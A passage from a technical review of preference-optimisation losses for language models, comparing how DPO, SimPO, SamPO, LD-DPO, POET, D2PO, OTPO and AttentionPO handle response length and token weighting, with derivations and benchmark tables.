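| 25 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 5,000 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.4 |

The two losses match at 50 tokens. At 500 tokens, the normalised loss gives each token a tenth of the gradient at the first step, but each token's log-probability can move ten times as far before the pair saturates. Optimisers such as AdamW largely cancel the difference in gradient size, but not the difference in saturation.

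An experiment that compares these two settings on answers of several hundred tokens therefore changes how short and long responses count relative to each other, and also loosens the tie to the reference model for nearly all of them. The looser tie could affect length by itself, since Park and colleagues got longer answers from plain DPO at smaller $\beta$. A fairer comparison would multiply the DPO $\beta$ by the typical response length in the dataset.

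### What averaging does to the best model

Length-normalised DPO passes the random-label test. With coin-flip labels, the loss is lowest when all responses have the same average log-ratio, $c$. If the data compared every possible response, the best model would give each response $y$ its reference probability times $e^{c|y|}$. Any nonzero $c$ would then raise every probability or lower every probability, which is impossible because they must add up to one. So $c$ is zero, and the best model is again the reference model.

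Informative labels can break this neutrality, even when the judges ignore length. Suppose the reference model gives equal probability to four answers, one good and one bad at each of two lengths, 100 and 400 tokens. Judges prefer either good answer to either bad one 60% of the time, and have no preference between the two good answers or between the two bad ones. At the minimum of the DPO loss with $\beta = 0.1$, each good answer has a probability of 49%. At the minimum of the normalised loss with $\beta = 5$, the long good answer has a probability of 68% and the short good answer 32%.

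The difference arises because the 60% preference fixes the gap per token, here at 0.081. This adds up to a log-ratio gap of 8 over 100 tokens and 32 over 400, so good and bad long answers move much further apart, and the long good answer ends up with the larger share. Real training runs usually stop well before the gaps get this large, so the example shows that the averaged loss has a different target, but not that models trained with it will write more.

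The division also breaks the derivation of DPO from the RLHF objective, because the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ no longer cancels once the two rewards are divided by different lengths.

### Dividing the whole loss instead

A trainer could also leave the summed margin alone and divide each pair's loss by its length. Pairs would then saturate exactly as in DPO, but long pairs would contribute less to each update.

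*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proves that outer weights of this kind do not change the best model for a squared loss. The method trains on single responses with numerical rewards. Its loss averages the squared residuals, where a response's residual is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the ideal model. A sum of squares with positive weights is zero only if every square is zero. So if the model can match the ideal probabilities, doing so is the unique minimum with or without a factor of one over length.

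If the model cannot match all the targets, the weights determine which errors remain. With equal residuals, a 100-token response adds ten times as much loss as a 1,000-token one.

The proof does not transfer directly to DPO because the log-sigmoid loss never reaches zero, but a similar argument works. If judges prefer one response with probability $p$, the average loss on that pair is lowest where $\sigma(m) = p$, and multiplying the loss by a constant does not move this point. The result therefore holds if the model can reach the best margin on every pair at once and the weight does not depend on which response won. Weighting by the pair's total length and TBPO's division by the length of the shorter response both meet the second condition.

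Dividing each pair's loss by the length of the chosen response biases the model toward shorter responses. Suppose a 400-token response and a 100-token response are each preferred half the time. The loss has four times the weight when the short one is preferred, so it is minimized at $\sigma(m) = 0.8$, where $m$ is the margin in favour of the short response. At $\beta = 0.1$, this makes the ratio of the short response's probability to the long one's about a million times what it was under the reference model.

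Most datasets have a single label per pair, so DPO has no finite best margin for the weights to preserve, and they affect only how quickly each pair's margin grows. In practice, Zhang's qualification about models that cannot fit everything therefore matters more for DPO than the theorem does. Outer division can also do harm within Zhang's own framework, because the token-level version relies on products of different tokens' residuals averaging to zero, and dividing each response's loss by its length breaks that cancellation.

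### SimPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, divide by length, drop the reference model and add a constant target margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big[\bar{\ell}(y_w) - \bar{\ell}(y_l)\big] - \gamma$$

Here $\bar{\ell}(y)$ is the average log-probability per token of response $y$ under the model in training.

*RainbowPO* (2024) points out that two of the three ingredients came from earlier losses. CPO removed the reference model, and ORPO averaged log-probabilities.

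The reference model is frozen and contributes no gradient, so the token coefficient still has magnitude $\beta\sigma(-m)/|y|$, and only the margin $m$ differs. In one setting, Meng and colleagues used $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1.6$. The margin then reaches zero only when the chosen response's average log-probability per token is 0.8 higher than the rejected one's, so its tokens are typically 2.2 times as probable.

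They use average log-probability because, they argue, it matches how models generate text. After DPO, the chosen response had the lower average log-probability in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly. The argument applies better to beam search, which compares candidate texts by their scores, than to ordinary sampling, which picks one token at a time and never compares whole responses. Removing the reference model also reduces running time by about 20% and memory use by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation.

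SimPO did well on the benchmarks of the time. In 2024, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained with it ranked first on Chatbot Arena among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### Random labels without a reference model

SimPO's margin depends on the model's own probabilities from the start, so it is not zero before training. Let $D$ be $\beta$ times the difference between two responses' average log-probabilities. With coin-flip labels, the average loss is

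$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(D-\gamma) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-D-\gamma)$$

This is lowest at $D = 0$ for any $\gamma$, so random labels push all responses towards the same average log-probability. If the data compared every possible response, the only model that satisfied this condition would give every token in the vocabulary, including the end token, the same probability at every position. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, it would write random text with an average length of 128,000 tokens.

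No sensible training run gets near that minimum, so the direction of the first steps matters more. With random labels, training lowers the probability of the response with the higher average log-probability and raises that of the other. Meng and colleagues found that longer responses in held-out data tended to have higher averages, with a rank correlation of 0.34 after SimPO and a similar value before it. On such data, the loss initially favours shorter responses, even though its minimum corresponds to extremely long ones.

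Suppose a 400-token answer averages −0.8 per token and a 100-token answer −1.0, with $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 1.4$. If the long answer is chosen, the margin is −0.9 and the pair weight is 0.71. If the short answer is chosen, the margin is −1.9 and the weight is 0.87. With $\gamma = 0$, the weights would be 0.38 and 0.62. The target margin therefore reduces the ratio between the two weights, because it moves both pairs towards the flat part of the sigmoid.

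### SimPO's test of its own normalisation

Meng and colleagues also trained SimPO without dividing by length. The table gives length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2 and raw win rates for Arena-Hard.

| Model and benchmark | Length, with division | Length, without | Win rate, with division | Win rate, without |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-Base, AlpacaEval 2 | 1,868 | 2,345 | 21.5% | 11.9% |
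| Mistral-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 2,193 | 2,067 | 32.1% | 19.1% |
| Mistral-Base, Arena-Hard | 699 | 851 | 16.6% | 9.4% |
| Mistral-Instruct, Arena-Hard | 539 | 679 | 21.0% | 16.3% |

Without division by length, the models produced long, repetitive text. Win rates fell in all four comparisons, and answers were longer in three. Setting $\gamma$ to zero did less damage, lowering AlpacaEval 2 scores by 4.7 and 1.2 points.

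The result is strong evidence for normalising a loss that has no reference model, but much weaker evidence for normalising DPO. Without a reference model, an unnormalised loss gets nearly all its gradient from pairs in which the longer answer was chosen, as the earlier example with 400 and 100 tokens showed. Even with $\beta$ lowered to 0.01, the starting weights in that example are 0.95 for those pairs and 0.047 for pairs in which the shorter answer was chosen.

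The measurements agree with this account. When the chosen response was shorter, training without normalisation left it less probable per token than the rejected one, as one would expect if training had almost no effect on these pairs. DPO avoids this problem because its margin starts at zero on every pair. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO's log-ratio partly normalises for length.

SimPO did not keep answers short either. On AlpacaEval 2, its answers were 13% to 26% longer than DPO's in three of four settings and 3% shorter in the fourth. The Mistral-Base model's average length was 914 before preference training, 1,477 after DPO and 1,868 after SimPO. Meng and colleagues argue that SimPO barely exploits length because its length-controlled win rates are higher than its raw ones, but for Mistral-Instruct the raw rate was higher, at 34.8% against 32.1%. The comparison is also a poor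 test of the claim, because it depends on whether a model writes less than the benchmark's baseline, not on whether training made it write more.

With preference labels from a stronger reward model, the Llama 3 results look better for SimPO. Both methods had a raw win rate of 47.5%, but SimPO's answers were shorter, with an average length of 1,777 against DPO's 2,000, so its length-controlled win rate was higher, at 53.7% against 48.2%.

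None of these comparisons isolates the effect of dividing by length, because SimPO also differs from DPO in having a target margin and no reference model. Most of the comparisons also differ in effective $\beta$. The self-generated training responses for Llama 3 averaged about 360 tokens, so for a given pair weight, a SimPO $\beta$ of 2.5 gives each token the same coefficient as a DPO $\beta$ of about 0.007. That is below 0.01, the lowest value Meng and colleagues tried for DPO.

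### Tests that keep the reference model

The SamPO paper, *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, contains a cleaner test. One of its variants, DPO-SANorm, averages each response's log-ratio and then multiplies both averages by the mean length of the pair:

$$m = \beta\,\frac{|y_w|+|y_l|}{2}\left[\frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\rho_\theta(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right]$$

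For responses of equal length this is exactly DPO, so the two methods can share a $\beta$ of 0.1, and differences arise only from pairs with unequal lengths. (The paper's results also include a method labelled "Length-normed DPO", but that is the explicit length penalty of Park and colleagues and involves no division.)

The experiment used Tülu 2 13B, whose AlpacaEval 2 answers averaged 262 tokens before training on UltraFeedback. DPO increased the average to 372 tokens, and DPO-SANorm increased it to only 283. DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 15.0% and an average accuracy of 52.8% on five other benchmarks, compared with 14.5% and 52.4% for DPO-SANorm. In this run, dividing by response length removed about four fifths of the added length with little loss in quality.

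There are two possible reasons, based on the gradient. First, with this rescaling, pair A's push on the end token's score at the first step is −0.0375, compared with −0.06 under DPO, so each label has less influence on length. Second, dividing by length removes the tilt towards long chosen responses after displacement. The experiment does not distinguish between these reasons, and it covers only one model and one dataset.

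*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* reports a less favourable result. Its method weights tokens by the model's attention to them when it judges a pair. An ablation on Llama-3-8B-Instruct added length normalisation to this method and raised $\beta$ from 0.005 to 2.0, which makes the two losses match at 400 tokens. The training responses averaged 357 tokens for chosen and 366 for rejected, so the two losses were close to equal in overall strength.

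| Benchmark | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---:|---:|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate | 60.77% | 62.00% |
| AlpacaEval, raw win rate | 58.29% | 55.69% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.19 | 6.79 |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 52.06% | 44.59% |

Shorter answers would explain why the raw win rate fell while the length-controlled one rose. They could also explain part of the drop on Arena-Hard, where the reported win rate has no length correction. The paper suggests another cause, which is that the normalised objective maximises average reward per token rather than the response's total reward. Some loss of this kind is plausible because normalisation breaks the link to the RLHF objective, but the paper offers the explanation as speculation and does not test it.

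In the Tülu 3 comparison, by contrast, only the normalised version of DPO improved overall on the early checkpoint. Together, the experiments give fair evidence that dividing by length can shorten answers, but their results on quality conflict.

### Answers that stop too soon

Models trained with length division can also give answers that are far too short. The SamPO paper started with Pythia-2.8B, a small model without instruction training. It gave the model one pass of supervised training on the chosen responses, then preference training on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues and on Reddit summaries. In the dialogues, SimPO's answers averaged 14.77 tokens. Where the preferred reply in the data was "I'll give you the links", the SimPO model wrote only "Sure!"

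DPO's answers in the same experiment averaged 250 tokens with a limit of 256, so most must have reached or nearly reached the limit. GPT-4 preferred SimPO's answers to the supervised model's 79% of the time, and preferred DPO's to the supervised model's 74% of the time. A pairwise judge can evidently favor a nearly empty reply when the alternative is worse. On the summaries, SimPO averaged 31.9 tokens and won 33% of comparisons, while DPO averaged 53.8 and won 61%. Some of SimPO's summaries were missing the subject of the sentence.

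One possible reason is the value of $\beta$. The SimPO runs used $\beta = 2.5$, which Meng and colleagues had chosen for much longer responses. By Park and colleagues' counts, responses average about 78 tokens in the dialogues and 37 in the summaries. At those lengths, 2.5 converts to a DPO $\beta$ of 0.032 and 0.07 respectively, compared with 0.007 at 360 tokens. Each token's coefficient was therefore roughly five to ten times as large as in the setting the value came from, and the loss had no reference model to limit how far the policy moved. The coefficients are larger still for very short replies. At equal pair weights, the end token of a 10-token reply is weighted 20 times as heavily as the end token of a 200-token reply.

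SimPO's initial lean towards short answers may have added to this, if the starting model also gave longer responses a higher average log-probability. Neither explanation has been tested directly. Restoring the reference model in one run and scaling $\beta$ to the response lengths in the data in another would help to separate them.

The same paper's results on UltraFeedback show that SimPO does not always produce very short answers. It lengthened Tülu 2 13B's answers from 262 tokens to 336 and shortened Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 421 to 375. The paper also found that SimPO's performance collapsed with $\beta = 0.1$ and three passes over the data. For a 360-token response, this $\beta$ corresponds to a DPO $\beta$ of less than 0.0003, at which pairs hardly saturate.

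### Very long reasoning traces

Length normalisation is still in use. *Limite 1B*, the report on the mathematics model Violetto, describes one pass of length-normalised DPO with $\beta = 5$, in 140 updates of 128 pairs each. Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Both sets included the models' reasoning. The length limit in training was 65,536 tokens, which was enough to avoid truncating any pair.

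At such lengths, the loss on a plain sum with the usual $\beta$ would saturate almost at once. With averaging at $\beta = 5$, two 5,000-token responses reach a margin of 2 only when their summed log-ratios differ by 2,000. Few pairs that long are likely to saturate in 140 updates, so the learning rate and the number of updates probably limit how far the model moves more than $\beta$ does.

A much smaller $\beta$ would also delay saturation in plain DPO. The practical advantage of averaging is that one value of $\beta$ gives the same margin for the same average change per token, whether a trace has 500 tokens or 50,000.

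*Limite 1B* claims that averaging keeps the preference signal from favouring shorter or longer responses. This is correct for random labels, but the example with four answers shows that it can fail when the labels carry information about quality. Violetto's final score of 94% on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition cannot confirm or refute the claim, because three reinforcement-learning runs and two further rounds of supervised training followed the DPO stage.

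## Weighting or dropping tokens

Dividing by length gives every token in a response the same smaller weight. Several other losses keep DPO's reference model and its single log-sigmoid per pair, but weight the tokens within a response unequally or drop some of them. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, write these losses in one form, with a weighted sum of token log-ratios in the margin:

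$$m = \beta\Big[\sum_{t}\omega_{w,t}\,\rho_{w,t} - \sum_{t}\omega_{l,t}\,\rho_{l,t}\Big]$$

Here $\rho_{w,t}$ and $\rho_{l,t}$ are the log-ratios of the tokens at position $t$ in the chosen and rejected responses, and $\omega_{w,t}$ and $\omega_{l,t}$ are their weights. A chosen token's coefficient is $+\beta\sigma(-m)\,\omega_{w,t}$ and a rejected token's is $-\beta\sigma(-m)\,\omega_{l,t}$. DPO sets every weight to 1.

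The total weight of a response is the sum of its token weights. Under DPO it equals the number of tokens. Li and colleagues attribute DPO's length bias to the gap between the two totals, because the chosen response has the larger total in most pairs. By itself, the gap favours neither long nor short answers, but it matters once log-probabilities have drifted. If the long response has total weight $W_L$ and the short one $W_S$, the earlier formula for pair A (long response chosen) and pair B (short response chosen) becomes

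$$m_A - m_B = \beta\,(W_L - W_S)\,(a+b)$$

provided that the changes in log-probability are unrelated to the weights. With equal totals, the two pairs saturate together, whatever the drift. Equal totals therefore remove the extra weight that DPO gives to long chosen responses when log-probabilities have fallen on balance.

### One pair under six schemes

Each of the following schemes treats a pair of 400 and 100 tokens differently.

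SamPO randomly samples tokens from the longer response, keeping as many as the shorter one has. If the responses have 400 and 100 tokens, each token in the longer one, including the end-of-sequence token, has a one in four chance of counting toward the loss.

LD-DPO splits the longer response at the length of the shorter one. If the shorter response has 100 tokens, the first 100 tokens of the longer one keep their full weight. LD-DPO raises the probability of each later token to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so the token's log-probability has weight $\alpha$ in the loss. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap* (2025) introduces POET, which cuts both responses to the length of the shorter one. This gives the same weights as LD-DPO with $\alpha = 0$.

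D2PO, the method of Shao and colleagues, weights the token at position $t$ by $\gamma^t$, counting from zero. At $\gamma = 0.98$, the value that worked best, a response's token weights sum to less than 50 however long it is, and the first 34 tokens contribute about half of that limit.

Li and colleagues' method, OTPO, weights tokens using optimal transport, a technique for moving mass from one distribution to another as efficiently as possible. In OTPO, the mass is token weight, and the method minimizes the total distance it moves, measured between the model's internal representations of the tokens. Tokens with a close counterpart in the other response get more weight. The method then scales each response's total weight to the length of the shorter response.

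AttentionPO, from *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, prompts the starting model to pick the better of the two responses and weights each response token by the attention it receives from the model's one-token verdict. It runs the comparison with the responses in both orders and averages the results. Each response's weights then add up to its length, as in DPO.

The table gives the totals and shows how the pair weights change in the earlier case of likelihood displacement, with a fall of 0.02 per chosen token and 0.08 per rejected token at $\beta = 0.1$. The entries for the two content-based methods rest on the assumption that the falls are unrelated to the weights.

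| Method | Total weight, 400 tokens | Total weight, 100 tokens | Weight of the long response's end token | Pair weight, long chosen | Pair weight, short chosen |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| DPO | 400 | 100 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.047 |
| SamPO | 100 | 100 | 1 in a quarter of draws, otherwise 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| LD-DPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 250 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| POET | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
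| D2PO, $\gamma = 0.98$ | 50 | 43 | 0.0003 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| OTPO | 100 | 100 | depends on content | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| AttentionPO | 400 | 100 | depends on content | 0.50 | 0.047 |

Most of the schemes also weaken a single label's effect on when the model stops. In the earlier example of stopping points, DPO's push on the end token's score was −1.2 when the long response was chosen. With evenly spaced stopping points, the push is −0.8 under LD-DPO with $\alpha = 0.5$, −0.4 under POET, −0.3 on average under SamPO and about −0.04 under D2PO. The signs reverse when the short response is chosen.

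None of the weights depends on which response the judge preferred. If the labels are assigned 50/50 at random, the reference model therefore remains a minimum of every loss in the table, and any bias towards long or short answers must come from the data or from drift during training.

### When the extra tokens matter

Sometimes the extra text makes one answer better. Suppose two answers share their first 99 tokens. The short one then stops, and the long one continues for another 301 tokens with a safety warning the answer needed. The judge prefers the long answer.

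Suppose the chosen response is the rejected response with a warning added at the end. Under DPO, the gradients from the shared tokens cancel exactly, because the same token after the same text gets a coefficient of $+\beta\sigma(-m)$ in one response and $-\beta\sigma(-m)$ in the other. The update raises the probability of the warning and lowers the probability of stopping before it.

POET also cancels the shared tokens, but it then cuts off all of the warning except its first token. Training then raises the probability of that token and lowers the probability of ending the answer there, so the model learns to write more but learns almost nothing about what to write. If the extra text had been padding and the judge had preferred the short answer, the same truncation would have usefully taught the model to stop there.

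LD-DPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ trains on the warning at about half strength. D2PO gives the warning's 301 tokens a combined weight of 6.8, compared with 301 under DPO. D2PO would give an error at position 250 of a mathematical solution a weight of 0.006.

SamPO gives each shared token an average weight of 0.25 in the long response and 1 in the short one, so the two copies no longer cancel. As a side effect, the update lowers the probability of the shared opening when the long response is preferred and raises it when the short one is. Length-normalised DPO has the same effect. Few real pairs share this much text, but answers to the same question often open in similar ways, so a milder effect is probably common.

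OTPO would tend to give the warning little weight, since nothing in the short answer resembles it. Li and colleagues defend this choice by analogy with majority voting, arguing that content appearing in both answers is more likely to address the question. Overlap is a plausible sign of relevance but a strange guide to preference, because a judge choosing between two answers has to go by what differs. The method makes more sense when the answers differ in matching places, such as "Paris" in one and "Lyon" in the other.

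Of these methods, only AttentionPO could give the warning more weight than DPO does, if the model attends to it when judging.

### SamPO's results and later tests

The experiments on these methods mostly used models from 2023 and 2024 with 2.8 to 13 billion parameters. Their scores no longer show what current models can do, but they are still useful for comparing losses applied to the same training data.

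*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* tests SamPO mainly in the same Tülu 2 13B experiment that tests averaging. SamPO's answers averaged 339 tokens, compared with 372 for DPO, so SamPO avoided 30% of DPO's increase in length. Its length-controlled win rate was 17.6%, compared with 15.0% for DPO, and the two methods had almost the same average accuracy on the five other benchmarks.

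The paper's reason for sampling instead of averaging is that averaging erases the variation among tokens. But over many draws, SamPO gives every token of the long response an average weight of 0.25. A trainer could assign that weight directly and avoid the noise that sampling adds. Suppose 20 of the 400 tokens have log-ratios of −5 and the rest have zero. A sample of 100 contains five of the 20 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.9, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the response's contribution to the margin averages −2.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.9.

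Li and colleagues in effect compared SamPO's random sampling with weighting, by giving every token of the longer response the same fractional weight. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate was 52.6% with weighting and 52.2% with SamPO, and answer lengths were within 1% of each other. The random sampling seems to make little difference.

SamPO's effect on length varied with the data and the model. In the SamPO paper's experiments with Pythia-2.8B, SamPO produced shorter dialogue answers than DPO (an average of 113 tokens versus 250) but longer summaries (70 versus 54). For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO left the average length unchanged at about 420 tokens, while SamPO reduced it to 375 and raised the length-controlled win rate from 23.2% to 32.0%.

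Shorter runs on the same Llama model varied $\beta$. SamPO's answers averaged 424 tokens at $\beta = 0.5$, 420 at 0.1 and 317 at 0.01. Park and colleagues found the opposite trend for DPO, so the extra freedom from a small $\beta$ does not always lead to longer answers. The length-controlled win rate rose from 26.7% at $\beta = 0.5$ to 33.1% at 0.01, so comparisons at a single $\beta$ can be misleading.

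In a larger-scale human evaluation, annotators judged the answers of a model based on Qwen1.5-72B to reading comprehension, logical reasoning and role-play tasks. On average, they accepted 70.0% of answers before preference training, 72.0% after DPO and 78.2% after SamPO.

SamPO's advantage over DPO was smaller in later papers that used it as a baseline. Its length-controlled win rate was higher than DPO's in all six settings tested by Liu and colleagues, four of six tested by Shao and colleagues, and one of four tested by Li and colleagues. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Liu and colleagues found that SamPO led DPO by 0.6 points, compared with the 8.8 originally reported. These later results may understate SamPO's advantage, because authors have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method, but the original gain was clearly not typical.

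### LD-DPO and the length-sensitivity coefficient

Liu and colleagues trained six models on UltraFeedback and measured the length of their AlpacaEval 2 answers in tokens. Before this training, the "Base" models had only supervised training on a dialogue dataset, while the others were the developers' own chat models.

| Model | Length before | Length, DPO | Length, SamPO | Length, LD-DPO | Length-controlled win rate, DPO | Length-controlled win rate, LD-DPO |
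|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-13B Base | 220 | 266 | 259 | 208 | 6.7% | 10.4% |
| Llama-2-13B Chat | 452 | 487 | 484 | 449 | 25.5% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 167 | 235 | 200 | 144 | 12.6% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 326 | 393 | 368 | 308 | 40.2% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2-7B Base | 173 | 204 | 187 | 155 | 10.2% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2-7B Instruct | 373 | 437 | 399 | 356 | 35.6% | 40.9% |

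LD-DPO's answers were 8% to 39% shorter than DPO's (rounded to 10–40% in the abstract). Its average accuracy on eight reasoning and knowledge tests was still 0.1 to 0.9 points higher than DPO's.

The comparison favours LD-DPO because Liu and colleagues tried ten values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1 and chose the best from benchmark results, but ran DPO only at $\beta = 0.1$. When Li and colleagues used LD-DPO as a baseline, it still had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO in all four settings, though by only 0.3 to 4.0 points. Its answers were 2% to 9% shorter than DPO's in three settings and slightly longer in the fourth.

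For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers became much shorter as $\alpha$ fell from 1 to 0.5, but only slightly shorter below 0.5. The weights in the displacement example follow a similar curve, with pair A having about eleven times the weight of pair B at $\alpha = 1$, three times at 0.5, and the same weight at 0. Benchmark scores were best at $\alpha = 0.5$ and declined as $\alpha$ approached 0. Liu and colleagues conclude that the excess tokens contain some of the qualities people prefer. Since $\alpha = 0$ gives POET's weights, this result is evidence against complete truncation for this model and dataset.

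Liu and colleagues also define a length-sensitivity coefficient as one minus the best value of $\alpha$. It was 0.7 for Llama-2-13B Chat, 0.5 for Llama-3-8B Instruct and 0.4 for Qwen2-7B Instruct, and 0.1 to 0.2 higher for the corresponding base models. They suggest that more capable models are less easily misled by length. The ordering is consistent with this, but it covers only three model families, and the models differ in much besides capability. A model could also score best at a low $\alpha$, and so have a high coefficient, for reasons unrelated to length.

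The totals cannot fully explain LD-DPO's effect on length. After LD-DPO training, all six models wrote shorter answers than they had before preference training. If LD-DPO only weakened DPO's length signals, the answers should have ended up between their original length and DPO's. LD-DPO also shortened answers more than SamPO did in every case, even though SamPO equalises the totals and LD-DPO does not at the values of $\alpha$ that worked best. It may matter that LD-DPO takes weight only from the end of the long response while SamPO takes it from throughout, but no experiment has isolated this difference.

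### D2PO and the loss on long chosen responses

Shao and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that DPO gives more weight to pairs with long chosen responses. They plotted the loss on 1,000 random pairs against the chosen response's length minus the rejected one's. Under DPO, the loss was large when the longer response was chosen and small when the shorter one was.

Loss and pair weight are linked by a simple formula:

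$$\sigma(-m) = 1 - e^{-\mathcal{L}}$$

A loss of 1.5 corresponds to a weight of 0.78, and a loss of 0.2 to a weight of 0.18. The plot therefore shows the tilt that the margin formula predicts when log-probabilities have fallen on balance. Another possible reason for the pattern is that when a judge prefers the shorter answer, the longer one may have an obvious fault, which would make the pair easier to learn.

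D2PO made the loss less uneven. For the pair of 400 and 100 tokens, it reduces the difference in total weight from 300 to under 7, which should reduce the tilt. But smaller totals also shrink every margin at a given $\beta$, which by itself brings every loss closer to its starting value of 0.69.

The same change of scale affects the comparison of win rates. Shao and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ for both methods. If changes are evenly spread over two 400-token responses, D2PO at that value saturates like DPO at 0.0125. D2PO's gains were largest when the models trained on their own answers, ranked by a reward model:

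| Model | Length-controlled win rate, DPO | Length-controlled win rate, D2PO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, D2PO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 47.6% | 53.5% | 42.4% | 47.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.4% | 59.7% | 56.7% | 66.4% |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | 53.3% | 62.1% | 59.0% | 62.3% |

With UltraFeedback's original responses, the gains in length-controlled win rate were 2.2 to 5.1 points. Human evaluators compared the Gemma models on 200 prompts from each benchmark and preferred D2PO's answers about two thirds of the time, with ties counted as half. The improvement looks real, but attributing it to the emphasis on early tokens would require a DPO run at a $\beta$ of about 0.01.

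Shao and colleagues seem to test this by setting $\gamma$ above 1, which emphasises late tokens, and performance fell below DPO's. But raising $\gamma$ also greatly increases the total weight. A 400-token response has a total weight of about 5,250 at $\gamma = 1.01$ and 138,000 at 1.02, so a pair's loss would saturate after tiny changes in log-probability. That alone could explain the poor results. Rescaling the weights to a constant total would give a fair test of early against late emphasis.

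Tests of other decay patterns on Gemma suggest that the exponential shape helps somewhat. Exponential decay gave a length-controlled win rate of 59.7%, compared with 54.7% for keeping only the first part of each response at full weight and 54.5% for a linear decline to zero. Shao and colleagues describe the two simpler patterns as worse than DPO, but both scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard than the DPO model in their main results. Both also produced answers about a tenth shorter than exponential decay did. The advantage of exponential decay is very unlikely to come from keeping late tokens, since all tokens after the first 200 together have less than 2% of the total weight.

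The paper also argues for choosing $\gamma$ below 1 using a theoretical upper bound on how far a trained model falls short of the best one. For a 400-token response at $\gamma = 0.98$, the bound is at least 700 times the maximum reward per token. No model can fall short by more than 800 times that amount, so the bound rules out very little and cannot explain the success of 0.98.

Because D2PO limits the total weight, it can also drop the reference model without dividing by length. In the earlier example without a reference model, a plain sum started pairs A and B at margins of −30 and +30. With D2PO's weights, the margins start at −0.66 and +0.66, and the pair weights start at 0.66 and 0.34. In the experiments on self-generated answers, D2PO performed about as well without a reference model as with one.

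### Equal totals or better token weights?

Li and colleagues ran an ablation that separates two features the other papers vary together: the total weight of each response and how that weight is distributed among its tokens. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own answers to UltraFeedback prompts. Their paper gives lengths in tokens, but the unit must be characters, because it puts the starting model's answers at 1,899, while the SamPO paper measured the same model's answers at 421 tokens.

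| Weights within a response | Total weight of each response | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Length |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uniform (DPO) | its own length | 48.1% | 51.5% | 2,168 |
| Optimal transport | its own length | 48.5% | 52.1% | 2,167 |
| Uniform | the shorter length | 52.6% | 46.4% | 1,796 |
| Similarity to the other response | the shorter length | 53.3% | 46.1% | 1,757 |
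| Optimal transport (OTPO) | the shorter length | 53.4% | 47.6% | 1,791 |
| Optimal transport | the mean length | 52.8% | 46.7% | 1,791 |
| Optimal transport | the longer length | 49.9% | 44.8% | 1,808 |

The two versions with unequal totals wrote equally long answers, and all five with equal totals wrote answers of about 1,800 characters. Setting the common total to the shorter, mean or longer length made almost no difference to answer length. This is strong evidence, for this model and dataset, that unequal totals made DPO's answers longer. Equal totals with uniform weights also account for 4.5 of OTPO's 5.2-point gain in length-controlled win rate over DPO. Optimal transport added little, and by itself it left length unchanged.

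In the other three settings, the effect on length was small. On HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, DPO lengthened the same model's answers by 46 characters and OTPO by 92. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, DPO and OTPO differed by less than 2% on both datasets. Equal totals correct only the length bias that unequal totals cause, and these runs may have had little of that bias.

OTPO's gains in length-controlled win rate in those settings were 0.5, 1.0 and 1.7 points. (The improvement of up to 10.9% in the paper's abstract is the relative form of the 5.2 points above.) The AttentionPO paper later tested OTPO on two Llama 3 models and found gains of 1.4 and 2.2 points over DPO, so a small advantage seems to replicate. OTPO's largest lead was on summaries, where it beat SamPO by 8.6 points, but that evaluation counted any summary over a set length as a loss, which favours methods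 that produce shorter outputs.

### Attention weights

AttentionPO keeps the total weights the same as in DPO and changes only how the weight is distributed across tokens. In the Llama-3-8B-Instruct data, the heaviest token in a response typically had about 33 times the average weight. The first token initially received 8% of all the attention, a known quirk of language models called an attention sink, so the method resets that token's share to the average.

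*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* reports that words such as "True", "Yes" and "No" received the highest weights, but this is partly an effect of response length. The reported weights add up to one within each response, so the tokens in an eight-token answer have an average weight of 0.125. "True" averaged 0.124 in the chosen responses of one dataset, about what an ordinary word would get in an answer that short, so its high weight doesn't by itself show that the model finds the decisive words.

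The results differed between the two models tested:

| Model and method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B Base, DPO | 22.9% | 17.7% | 6.54 | 38.5% |
| Llama-3-8B Base, AttentionPO | 21.6% | 20.2% | 6.52 | 49.7% |
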